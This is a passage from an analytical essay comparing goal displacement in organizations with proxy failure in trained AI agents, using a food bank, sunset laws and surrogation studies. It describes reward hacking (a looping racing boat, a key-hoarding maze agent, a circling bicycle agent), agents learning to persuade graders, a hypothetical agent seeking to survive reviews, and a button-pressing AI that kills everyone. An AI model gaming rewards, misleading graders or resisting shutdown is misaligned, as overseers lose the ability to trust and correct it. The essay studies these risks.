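In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, the psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with the shortcuts people use in making judgements. Someone judging how common plane crashes are may consider how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall is a proxy for frequency and can mislead, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with the person's own. The people of Hanoi did have conflicting aims, since they wanted a steady income more than they wanted fewer rats.

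John and colleagues argue that proxy failure doesn't require agents to have aims of their own, because selection alone can produce it. If it did depend on conflicting aims, much of what happens to employees would have no counterpart in an agent that starts training without any. The racing boat supports their argument, since the agent had no earlier interest in targets. They also don't count mental shortcuts as proxies, because they want a proxy to be a single quantity that mathematical models can handle. This is a problem for their own list, because a rule such as "ask for proof of address" isn't a quantity. A supervisor could count breaches of the rule, but Merton's officials were not trying to achieve a score.

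Jonathan Bartlett, who writes on theoretical biology, objected that the theory confuses two kinds of selection. A person can choose a step because of where it will lead, even if it brings no benefit yet, while natural selection can't favour a trait before it is useful. John and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a "functional equivalence" between the two. This is a modest claim, because two systems can do the same job through different mechanisms, and knowing how to fix one may not help with the other.

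The ecologist Peter Nonacs denied that the newborn opossums were an example of proxy failure. He argued that a newborn that wins a teat may become a mother, so evolution should favour whatever forearms give it the best overall chance of becoming one. John and colleagues answered that a proxy fails only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is uniquely correct. This is reasonable, but it makes the four terms (proxy, regulator, goal and agent) easy to apply, so their fitting two cases is weak evidence of a common cause.

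The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can reward themselves through imagination, so a proxy that makes a good story may become a goal even if it predicts nothing in the outside world. For instance, a collector may treasure the belief that Matisse painted a picture, whoever really painted it. John and colleagues agree that a proxy can become a goal in this way, and mention people who pursue money for its own sake. This process would turn a means into an end in itself, but it may be peculiar to minds like ours. It has no obvious counterpart in an agent whose reward comes from outside and doesn't depend on what it imagines. Ainslie's argument also concerns human motivation in general, and doesn't show how often officials come to value their rules for their own sake.

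### When does maximizing a proxy do harm?

An incomplete proxy can still do good, as waiting-time targets did in English hospitals. In 2020 the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to find out when a proxy does harm. Neth has since re-examined their model.

In the model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as how many parcels a food bank delivers and how much help it gives with welfare claims. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. Every feature uses limited resources and has a lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits down to that level, because the optimizer can move any resources an omitted feature still uses to one the proxy includes.

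In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features, x and y. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither feature can be negative. Suppose x stands for parcels and y for help with claims, both in suitable units. A food bank that starts with 3 of each and tries to maximize parcels alone might pass through these stages.

| Parcels (x) | Help with claims (y) | True utility (x + y) |
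|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the food bank gains, because it has spare resources. Once those are used up, each further increase in parcels does less good than the help it displaces. The highest possible utility is 6.64, with about 3.32 each of parcels and help. Holmström and Milgrom's employee, who stops doing unmeasured work as soon as measured work earns a bonus, ends up at the same kind of extreme.

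Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition for more serious harm. Roughly, the condition is that trading away any one feature without limit must eventually push true utility below any given level. If it holds, maximizing the proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an omitted feature may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. For example, a food bank that starts with 2 of each has a utility of 4, and maximizing parcels raises that to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, including some in which proxies can clearly do harm.

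Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state always contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature, so maximizing the proxy can't produce the best result. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually do harm. The food bank that starts with 3 of each meets both conditions, but the one that starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

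These results describe what happens in the long run, but the length of that run is unspecified. People in organizations often stop well before the extreme, because they get tired, object or feel guilty. Neth expects proxy failure to be a particular concern with AI systems, since developers often train them under heavy optimization pressure. The model also assumes that the optimizer pursues the proxy, so it can be used to predict what an optimizer will sacrifice for parcels, but not whether anyone came to value them.

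### Four candidates

Two processes share a mechanism if the same causal steps produce the result in both. They share only a structure if their parts are arranged in the same way but different causal steps connect them. A formal model may then apply to both, but a remedy may not. If they share neither, they only resemble each other. The comparisons below apply this standard to the four most plausible candidates for a mechanism that organizations share with the training of AI agents.

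| Candidate | Employee as the agent | Organization as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A means that always accompanied the end, and no longer does | Same mechanism for habits, same structure for deliberate choices | Same structure |
| Frequent feedback on the means, rare feedback on the end | Same structure | Same structure |
| Stored lessons without their reasons | Mere resemblance | Same structure |
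| Selection for whatever persists | Mere resemblance | Same structure among an organization's members, mere resemblance between organizations |

Collecting keys always helped the agent in its training mazes, and checking papers always kept the food bank's shares fair until a family arrived whose papers had burned. In both cases, experience gave the learner little reason to separate the means from the end. If hoarding keys reduces an agent's reward by a fifth in mazes with spare keys, but only one training maze in a hundred has them, hoarding reduces the total reward by 0.2 per cent, which is a weak incentive to learn anything better. A volunteer who meets one unusual family in a hundred also gets little practice at making exceptions.

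People in organizations and trained agents probably form habits through the same mechanism. John and colleagues describe how unexpected rewards bring bursts of dopamine, which help the brain adjust the connections behind whatever led to the reward. Many training methods similarly adjust an agent according to the difference between the reward it expected and the one it received. Burke's chickens may have learned to run towards the bell in this way, and a volunteer may have learned to ask for papers without thinking. But the director can also tell a volunteer what the rule is for. If the volunteer understands the purpose and still turns the family away, we need another explanation, such as fear of blame.

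Customers had rewarded Facit for making mechanical calculators, and the product outlasted the conditions that had made it successful, as key-collecting did in the new mazes. At Facit, however, this happened because the sales staff kept asking the remaining customers what they wanted, not because dopamine or a training method had strengthened a response.

### Frequent and rare feedback

If the food bank counts its parcels every week and surveys hunger every five years, it receives about 260 reports on the means for every report on the end. This imbalance may partly explain why intangible goals are so easily displaced, as Warner and Havens argued. John and colleagues add that employees may have little motivation to work towards an organization's goal unless the rewards are prompt, fairly certain and personal. Managers therefore have a good reason to base rewards on weekly counts.

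Developers have a similar problem when an agent rarely reaches its goal, so they sometimes reward it for progress along the way. The agent is then much like an employee with a bonus for packing, or a charity whose donors ask only for the parcel count. The models of proxies apply well to all three because they assume only that resources are limited and that the measure omits something valuable. But the three cases share a structure without sharing a mechanism, since training changes the agent itself, while the employee may simply want the money.

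Frequent feedback on a means doesn't necessarily make it an end. If developers reward only deliveries, the delivery robot's own value estimates still give it a favourable signal each time it reaches the charger. Those estimates depend on the deliveries that follow, so they should fall with further training if charging stops helping. The outcome depends on whether the rarer feedback on the goal ever corrects the feedback on the means. That might not happen at the food bank if the trustees file away the hunger survey and the volunteers see only the weekly count on the wall.

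### Lessons without reasons

Barbara Levitt and James March argued in *Organizational Learning*, a 1988 review, that organizations learn by turning experience into routines, such as rules, procedures and technologies. Routines can stay in use long after the people who developed them have left, so new staff learn the routine without the history behind it. The volunteers who turn the family away, for example, may never have heard that several people collected parcels twice a week during the food bank's first winter.

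A trained agent's value estimates also preserve what it learned without the reasons, since each estimate is a number with no record of why it is high or low. Suppose the robot values a visit to the charger at 9 units, and the developers then fit a battery that never runs down, so charging is now worth 0. If each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error, the robot will still overvalue charging by about 3.1 units after ten visits. If training has stopped, the estimate won't change at all. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings could adapt sooner, because the agent could work out that charging was pointless once its model included the new battery.

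The food bank and the robot both act on a stored conclusion after the facts behind it have changed. The food bank has an advantage, because someone could search the old minutes or call a founder to learn the original reasons. The comparison is much weaker for a new volunteer, who never learned from experience that checking papers prevents double claims. The volunteer is following an instruction and could ask the director to explain it.

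Levitt and March also described competency traps, in which an organization keeps an inferior procedure because it has become good at it through practice. A packing team that manages 70 parcels an hour with its old method and 50 with a new one may give up the new one, even if a month's practice would have raised its rate to 100. The team can get stuck this way without valuing the old method for its own sake. So can an agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because it seldom tries alternatives for long enough to learn whether they are better.

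### What survives

Selection can make a population more cautious without changing any of its members, as in Hannan and Freeman's account of why rigid organizations last. The Price equation, which describes how hint-following spreads during training, also describes how cautious charities come to outnumber bold ones because the bold ones close sooner. In both cases, a trait becomes more common if it is associated with whatever the selection process keeps.

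Selection among charities, however, keeps those that stay open, whereas training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, whether or not it helped the agent to keep running. An agent rewarded for leaving a maze quickly will learn to end the run as soon as it can. The survival of cautious charities is therefore no reason to expect trained agents to value their own continuation. That expectation would need separate evidence, for example that staying in operation had earned them reward. Developers do choose which versions of a model to keep, which is more like selection among charities, but they usually choose by performance.

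The resemblance is closer within a single organization such as the SPD, where departures shifted the balance among the members. Training can similarly change a model by strengthening one of its strategies and weakening another. In this comparison, the party is the agent and its members are competing strategies. The comparison doesn't extend to individual employees, because a cautious clerk stays the same when bolder colleagues resign.

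## Where does the comparison between organizations and trained agents fail?

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that an organization's goal can be displaced without any member's values changing. Terminalization is a change in what a single agent pursues for its own sake. When a food bank puts handing out parcels ahead of feeding hungry households, perhaps nobody in it has come to value parcels for their own sake.

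In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, 2019). They saw a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their conflicts. If they were right, a food bank can't literally come to value parcels. Saying that it does must be shorthand for something about the trustees, the staff and the deals between them.

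### Three trustees and a vote

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011), partly with a puzzle about majority voting. Suppose the food bank has three trustees who agree that it should keep sending parcels if two statements are both true and stop otherwise.

| Trustee | Many households are still hungry | Parcels feed them better than any other scheme would | Keep sending parcels |
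|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's views are consistent. Ben would switch to shopping vouchers, and Carol thinks the food bank has done its job and should close. Yet a majority accepts each of the two reasons for sending parcels, and a majority also rejects sending them.

List and Pettit argue that a group in this position needs a way to adopt some of its members' judgements and accept whatever follows from them, even if the members don't. For example, the board could vote only on the two reasons. It would then keep sending parcels, although two of the three trustees think it should stop. If Ben is right about vouchers, the food bank is passing up a better way to relieve hunger in order to protect its parcels. That is goal displacement, even though none of the trustees is attached to parcels.

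Critics reply that members vote strategically. If Ben knows that the board will vote only on the reasons, he can vote against the statement about hunger even though he believes it. Carol will vote the same way, and the parcels will stop. The minutes will record that the board thinks hunger is no longer widespread, which would mislead anyone who treated the board as an agent with beliefs of its own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the voting argument and concludes that the argument bears on how to design institutions but does not show that groups have minds.

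List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. If we can't explain a firm's behaviour without attributing goals to it, he argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has them. Internal power struggles don't rule this out, as long as we still need to attribute goals to the firm to explain what it does overall.

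On List's view, a food bank could literally pursue parcels for their own sake. But this would be a fact about the pattern of its decisions, so we couldn't infer that Ann, Ben or Carol had changed. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* presents a method for working out an organization's preferences from its members' preferences and the rule that combines them. Suppose two managers each independently approve half of all proposals. If both must agree, 25 per cent of proposals succeed, but if either can approve one alone, 75 per cent do. A food bank that switched from the looser rule to the stricter one would become far more cautious, even though neither manager had changed.

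The best reply is that a trained agent may not be very unified either. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes goal-directedness as something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, further along, a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. An agent made up of many learned responses might resemble a committee more than a person with a single aim. Teams of AI agents are even more like organizations, since they can behave worse than single agents even when nobody has retrained the model.

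The behaviour of organizations and agents can be compared, but an organization's behaviour can change while its members' values stay the same. The responses inside one network are not people with values of their own, so goal displacement in an organization is little reason to expect an agent's terminal goals to change.

### What employees bring with them

Employees need money and want other people's respect before any organization hires them. Much of the evidence about organizations depends on these existing needs and desires. The SPD's officials needed their wages, and Blau's interviewers wanted good evaluations. Both groups could neglect their organization's purpose without acquiring a new desire.

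We can say that an interviewer held short meetings only to get a good evaluation, because we know how much a good evaluation mattered to the interviewer. The agent that collected keys in mazes had no such interests before training, so the same explanation would apply to it only if training had first given it a goal of obtaining reward.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also emphasizes this difference, arguing that people have inherent values, whereas the "values" of an AI agent are the objective function its developers program. The contrast with people is sound, but the account of the agent is too simple, because the maze agent collected keys it couldn't use even though nobody had programmed it to.

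Language models are a harder case because they have dispositions before reinforcement learning begins. They first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, including stories about clerks who fear for their pensions and employees who flatter the boss. Reinforcement learning could strengthen one of these patterns instead of creating a new one. A model might therefore protect its position much as an official would, even though it has no pension.

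Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) caution in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that a language model's development includes no genuine human experience and did not follow the evolutionary path that shaped human social behaviour. The model may have learned how someone with a mortgage talks to a manager without having a mortgage itself. We can't tell from the text alone whether it will act as that person would, so researchers have to test it.

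These early dispositions also make terminalization harder to show. A model that defers to procedures after reinforcement learning may already have learned to do so from text, in which case the reward did not turn a means into an end. Researchers can check this by testing a version of the model saved before reinforcement learning began. They can't go back and test the public works secretary, who may have liked rules before the city hired her.

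### Bonuses and parameters

A bonus works by giving people who know about it a reason to act. If the food bank introduces a bonus for packing but doesn't tell the packers, they will work as they did before until they find out. Reinforcement learning instead alters the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rewarded actions become more likely, whether or not the agent knows about the reward.

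A packer who hears about a bonus for night shifts can volunteer at once, but a simple agent has to try a rewarded action, perhaps by chance, before training can strengthen it. Economic models such as Holmström and Milgrom's assume that employees know how their pay depends on their work. These models may therefore predict that an agent will exploit a reward even when it has never tried the behaviour that would earn it.

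The difference also affects devaluation tests. English medical practices knew that their payments for recorded lifestyle advice had ended, so if they had kept recording it, their reasons would have needed explaining. But if developers stop training the delivery robot, it will carry on as before because nothing is changing its parameters, so its persistence is no evidence of what it pursues for its own sake. Giving the robot the battery that never runs down would be a better test.

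Some recent models, however, can represent their grader's criteria and adjust their behaviour to meet them, as the o3 experiments showed. A model that does this after reading documents about the grader resembles an employee who has read a notice about a bonus. The difference is therefore much smaller for these models than for the maze agent. It remains because training can also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs about the grader, though people also form habits without noticing what reinforced them.

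### When one faction wins

When members of an organization complain of goal displacement, they may be objecting to goals that a rival faction has won. Cyert and March argued that members of a coalition win one another's support through side payments, which include money, authority and, above all, policy commitments that help determine the organization's goals. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who gains a majority by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. A finance professor might complain that the school has lost sight of its purpose, while a strategy professor might think it is finally pursuing the right one.

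Suppose some of the food bank's founders wanted to relieve hunger, while others mainly wanted to give lonely people a reason to meet. Packing parcels served both aims, so the founders never had to choose between them. When somebody proposes replacing the parcels with vouchers, the second group fights to keep the packing room. This looks like means-ends inversion to the first group, but the second group is defending its original purpose.

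People also disagree about what AI systems are for. LaCroix argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by a system have the least opportunity to correct it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats control as relative, so one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it.

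These are good replies to anyone who assumes that every AI system has one agreed purpose. But the people who argue about a food bank's purpose also run it, and each can steer it a little. The people who argue about the delivery robot's purpose are outside the robot, and their decisions leave a record in its reward function. Researchers can compare the robot's behaviour with that record even if nobody thinks the reward was a good one, but they have no equally precise record for most organizations.

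### Leavers, rivals and copies

If a fifth of the food bank's staff leave each year, only about a third of the original staff will remain after five years. The food bank may put parcels first because different people work there, so a researcher would have to follow individuals to show that anyone had come to value parcels. A trained agent has no staff to replace, and its developers can compare saved versions of the same network. But they do eventually replace the whole model, and a new model trained on an old one's output may pick up some of its behavior, much as recruits learn from experienced colleagues.

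Outsiders can also correct an organization. Clients can leave for a rival, and courts can order it to change. An agent whose parameters are fixed won't learn from either. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but the developer is also an organization, and its own measures can miss the problem. For example, a company that judges its robots only by completed deliveries may never notice their needless detours to the charger.

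A larger difference is that trained agents can be copied. Suppose each of 100 volunteers independently has a 10 per cent chance of coming to treat the rule about proof of address as absolute. About ten will do so, and the others may notice that something is wrong. Suppose instead that 100 robots run copies of one trained model, which had the same 10 per cent chance of acquiring this fault. The expected number of faulty robots is still ten, but either all of them have the fault or none do.

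Copies can still behave differently if they receive different instructions, as agents with different jobs in a team do. Copying also helps developers, because when they find a fault in one copy they know the others have it too, whereas a food bank that finds one rigid volunteer still has to check the other ninety-nine.

### Contracts with gaps

In the best-known careful use of the comparison, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that designing a reward function is like writing a contract. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee every circumstance or describe it precisely enough. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) summarizes the argument as an analogy between incomplete contracts and rewards that may be misspecified.

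Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argued that contracts between people work partly because law and culture supply terms that the contracts leave out. Suppose the food bank pays a driver for each parcel delivered, and the driver finds an elderly man collapsed on a doorstep. The driver calls an ambulance and waits, although the contract doesn't mention this. A robot rewarded only for deliveries has nothing similar to fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research into AI systems that could use law and culture to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

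The argument avoids most of the problems with the comparison because it compares a contract with a reward function and doesn't assume that employees and agents have similar minds. It even depends on a difference between them. Language models have since learned many of the unwritten terms of contracts from text, although they don't always apply them. But the argument explains only how a reward can fail to express what developers want, so it doesn't cover the keys-and-chests experiment, where the reward was correct.

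LaCroix draws on the broader principal-agent framework, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may have different interests or better information. In the economic version, different interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a problem. An employer who could see everything could write a contract that gave a selfish employee good reason to work well. An employee who shares the employer's aims may still do the wrong thing because one of them lacks information. For example, the inspectors who didn't report the cold temperatures on Challenger's boosters surely wanted the launch to be safe.

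The framework helps distinguish a bad objective from missing information and from a dispute about whose interests count. It is less useful for explaining terminalization, because the standard economic models take the agent's interests as given. They can predict what an agent that values keys will do, but they can't explain how it came to value them.

Philosophers have also used corporations as a model for deciding whether AI systems can be morally responsible. List tentatively argues that both corporations and AI systems might qualify under certain conditions, whereas Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think the differences between them make corporations an inappropriate model. Neither conclusion would explain how a means becomes an end. For example, a court can hold a company responsible for fraud without deciding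 whether its managers had come to value sales figures for their own sake.

### Are corporations misaligned superhuman agents?

Some writers argue that dangerous artificial agents already exist in the form of corporations. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* begins with a thought experiment about an AI that wants people to press a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI eventually works out that it can get more presses by killing everyone and automating the button. The piece compares this AI to companies that pursue profit instead of human welfare.

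The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in an essay for BuzzFeed that technology executives who feared a ruthless superintelligence were unconsciously describing their own form of capitalism. He wrote that the people who run corporations can stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted much of the comparison but rejected the conclusion that fears about AI were absurd. He agreed that corporations and future AI systems could both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value. He pointed out that everyone at Facebook knows people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He compared Chiang's reasoning to arguing that because fusion power plants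 would resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power plants and nobody will ever build an artificial one.

Alexander was right that a resemblance to corporations can't show that AI is safe. If anything, a shared mechanism would be a reason to worry about both. Several readers replied that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism, which could be real whatever happens with AI. This seems fair too. Another reader preferred the science-fiction writer Charles Stross's version, in which corporations are "slow AI" whose history helps predict how computer-based AI will develop.

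That reader also thought corporations were a better model for AI than human minds, because neither a corporation nor a computer has human emotions. But a corporation acts through people, who do have emotions and can leak documents or refuse orders. A corporation also can't copy its best managers, as Xian and colleagues point out, and communication becomes harder as it grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 100 people form 4,950. AI developers can copy a capable model, though the copies still have to coordinate. Corporate history may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI systems could act or how reliably people could slow them down.

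The word "misaligned" also covers two different problems: having the wrong goal from the start, and replacing the original goal with a means to it. A company set up to make money from cigarettes harms other people by successfully pursuing its original goal. Such companies illustrate the danger of pursuing the wrong goal, but they are not evidence that means tend to become ends. A better example would be a company that kept increasing its sales after doing so had begun to reduce its profits, although its managers might only be protecting their bonuses.

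### What can still be inferred

Some predictions about measures hold despite all these differences. If a developer rewards the delivery robot for parcels delivered per hour, the experience of English hospitals is a reason to check what the rate leaves out, such as whether the robot abandons parcels in the rain. This applies whether or not the robot resembles a hospital manager, as long as it learns ways to raise the rate during training.

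We can also learn from organizations what to look for in trained agents, but not how often it will happen. The conduct of the SPD's leaders is a reason to test whether an agent gives up its assigned task to keep itself running. But even if half of all political parties put their own survival first, we couldn't conclude that half of all trained agents would. Party officials have salaries and decades of friendships to protect, while an agent's tendencies depend on its training.

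Evidence about agents can occasionally also help explain organizations. The maze agent kept collecting keys although it had no salary, colleagues or reputation to protect. This shows that a learner can persist with a useless means without any outside interest in it, so a researcher who finds a clerk doing the same shouldn't assume that the clerk gains a hidden advantage. The researcher would still have to check for other motives, because the clerk might be afraid of the supervisor.

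## What prevents or reverses goal displacement, and does it work for trained agents?

A remedy for goal displacement has to fit its cause. A promise of protection may be enough for clerks who follow a useless rule because they fear their supervisor, but it won't help those who have forgotten what the rule was for. Most remedies try to change incentives, and researchers have usually tested them by measuring spending or scores, so they can seldom tell whether anyone's values changed.

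### Agencies with an expiry date

A government agency normally continues until somebody makes the effort to close it, and its staff have good reason to resist. Under a sunset law, the agency instead ends on a set date, usually four to twelve years ahead, unless the legislature votes to renew it. Colorado passed the first modern version in 1976 and 35 other states followed within five years, as Daniels recounts in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. States had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982, but only about 325 by January 1989. Twelve states soon repealed or suspended their laws. Florida closed 90 agencies and created 104 new ones.

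In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) counted 505 more recent reviews in 11 states. Of these, 104 (21 per cent) ended a board or law. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounts for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share is about 11 per cent.

Closing an agency can change less than it seems to, because its work may continue elsewhere. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews since 1977 have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 whose work it merged or moved elsewhere. In 2025, for example, Texas abolished its lottery commission, which reviewers had found too passive, and gave the lottery to the licensing department.

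Estimates of the savings from sunset reviews vary widely. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put Texas's savings at $27 for every dollar spent on reviews, while the Texas Sunset Commission puts them at $17. The commission has an interest in reporting a high figure. One Texas senator who had served on it twice proposed abolishing it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness. South Carolina carried out 117 reviews over 20 years and closed two minor agencies. It dropped the programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

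The economist Jonathan Waller found no significant difference in spending in a simple comparison of states with and without sunset laws. When Waller tried to isolate the laws' effect in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (2009), they seemed to reduce spending, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely rather than because they closed obsolete agencies. Quandt and Jones, in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), estimate that sunset laws raised a state's output per person by 59.8 per cent, which is far too much to believe. Using a second method, they found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about 3,000 dollars per person.

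Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, suggests that the benefits came early because agencies later learned how to survive a review. If so, the threat of closure may worsen the problem it was meant to solve, because an agency that has to win a vote every six years has more reason to think about its survival than one that can take it for granted.

Developers could easily give a trained agent an expiry date too. An agent that pursues only its task would not object, unless stopping prevented it from finishing. But an agent that wanted to continue, and understood that a review would decide whether it could, would have the same reason as a state agency to impress its reviewers.

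### More measures and fewer warnings

Choi and colleagues found less surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal itself, when people's pay depended on several measures. But adding measures can do harm. Texas's separate pass rates for each group of pupils led some schools to exempt more black and Hispanic pupils from the tests.

The multitask model shows how extra measures can help without being good enough. Suppose the food bank employee who packs parcels and helps with welfare claims also visits people who can't leave home. Each task again brings the town a benefit of ten times the square root of the hours spent on it. The employee still works eight hours on a flat wage and nine with a bonus of 1 per hour, and divides the time as the employer asks whenever two tasks pay equally.

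| What earns the bonus | Packing | Welfare claims | Visits | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.67 hours | 2.67 hours | 2.67 hours | 49.0 |
| Packing | 9 hours | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Packing and claims | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 0 | 42.4 |

The second measure repairs much of the damage from the first, but the town would still be better off with no bonus.

If the trustees can't afford to measure all three tasks every month, they could measure one, chosen at random after the work is done. Every hour would then earn the same bonus on average, so an employee who cared only about average pay would have no reason to neglect any task. This doesn't work if staff can guess which task will be measured, or if nobody can measure the visits. Staff may also resent pay that depends on luck.

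Bloomfield (2017), in *EAA PhD Forum 2017 Presentation*, proposes ways to stop people from managing a measure, including limiting transparency, reducing measurement error, weakening the incentive, and restricting employees' discretion over their work and reports. The presentation does not test them.

Audits mainly catch false figures. Strategic Finance gives the example of an IT help desk that judges technicians by the number of requests they close. An audit of the records can catch a technician who invents requests, but not one who answers only the easy ones, because that technician's records are accurate.

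For trained agents, the equivalent of an unannounced measure is a test that developers never use in training. The test stays informative only while it has no influence on the agent. If developers run it on twenty versions of a model and release the one that scores best, they are selecting for the test score and may end up with a version that does well for the wrong reasons.

### Letting people explain

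A technician will be less tempted to avoid difficult requests if the boss will read an explanation of why one took all day. The most direct test of this remedy is an experiment with experienced chess players, reported in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019).

In each of three rounds, the players studied ten unfinished games and bet on whether white or black would win. They also saw the material count, a simple score based on which pieces each side has left but not on where they stand. A chess program's engine score accounts for both. In two of the games, the engine scores were almost the same, 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and 0. An experienced player should bet about equally on the two, so consistently larger bets on games like the first show a bias towards the simple measure.

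The players bet for themselves in the first and third rounds. In the second, they bet for a boss, who divided a bonus among four players after seeing their bets and the material counts but not the boards. Everyone wrote reasons for their bets, but only half the players knew the boss would read them.

Players whose reasons went unread became more biased towards material in the second round. They were still biased in the third, when there was no boss to please and a bad bet could only cost them money. Players whose reasons the boss read kept betting much as they had at first. Both groups wrote reasons, so writing alone was not enough to protect people from the bias.

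The third round suggests that surrogation is easier to prevent than to reverse. A player who only wanted the bonus should have gone back to betting sensibly once it ended. But a habit formed over ten bets could also have lasted into the next ten, and a single session can't show how long the bias would last in an office. Reports take time to write and read, and employees may eventually learn which explanations their boss likes to hear.

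That last problem could be worse for trained agents. A language model can explain its work to a grader, but training will reinforce whatever explanations the grader rewards, true or not. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if supervisors reward an agent because of their false beliefs, the agent may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. Another remedy for surrogation, letting people help choose the strategy, has no clear counterpart in ordinary training, where developers choose the reward.

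### The case for following the rule

Organizations can make rigid rules more flexible by giving front-line staff discretion. The food bank's director, for example, could let volunteers decide whether to help a family without proof of address. But Bloomfield's advice on measures supports the opposite approach, and there is a strong case for keeping the rule even when it produces a bad result.

Suppose 50 people a year arrive without papers. Twenty come from honest families like the one whose flat burned down, and 30 have already collected a parcel that week. Volunteers who use their own judgement are right seven times out of ten. Each time they give someone a second parcel, another hungry household goes without one.

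| | Honest families helped | Second parcels handed out | Net effect on households fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion at first | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Discretion once 90 people try for a second parcel | 14 | 27 | −13 |

Discretion works better until people learn that a good story is enough to get food. After that, more households get fed under the strict rule, although 20 honest families are still turned away and each refusal looks heartless to onlookers.

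The volunteers' mistakes would probably also affect some people more than others. People tend to believe those who resemble them or who tell their story well, so a shy family with little English may do better under a rule that volunteers must ask everybody the same question. Some of the receptionists Blau studied at the employment agency used their discretion to treat clients unequally by race.

Rules also let people plan. A mother who knows what papers the food bank requires can find them before she pays for the bus, and can complain if a volunteer asks for something else. A volunteer who has no power to make exceptions is not worth bribing or threatening. In a government office, a clerk may also have no right to make exceptions, because voters can remove the politicians who wrote a rule but not the clerk who quietly replaces it with a personal view of who deserves help.

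Someone who applies a rule when it does harm may therefore still be serving the rule's purpose. This can justify obeying the rule, but not refusing to improve it. A volunteer who turns the family away and then asks the director to change the rule still cares about its purpose.

A compromise is to let volunteers refer unusual cases to someone with authority, who records the reason for each exception so that the next family in the same position gets the same answer. The drawback is delay, which matters to people who are hungry. The surveys of bureaucratic personality compared people who already worked under different conditions, so they can't show whether giving staff more discretion would make them less attached to rules.

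Developers also have to choose between fixed rules and judgement for AI agents, but the drawbacks are different. Copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to judge similar cases alike, which removes some of the unfairness that comes from clerks judging differently, but they will also share any prejudice and tend to accept the same false stories.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

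Developers have a remedy for rewards that make progress towards a goal an end in itself. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away. If the reward were one point per metre of approach, each lap would earn 40 points.

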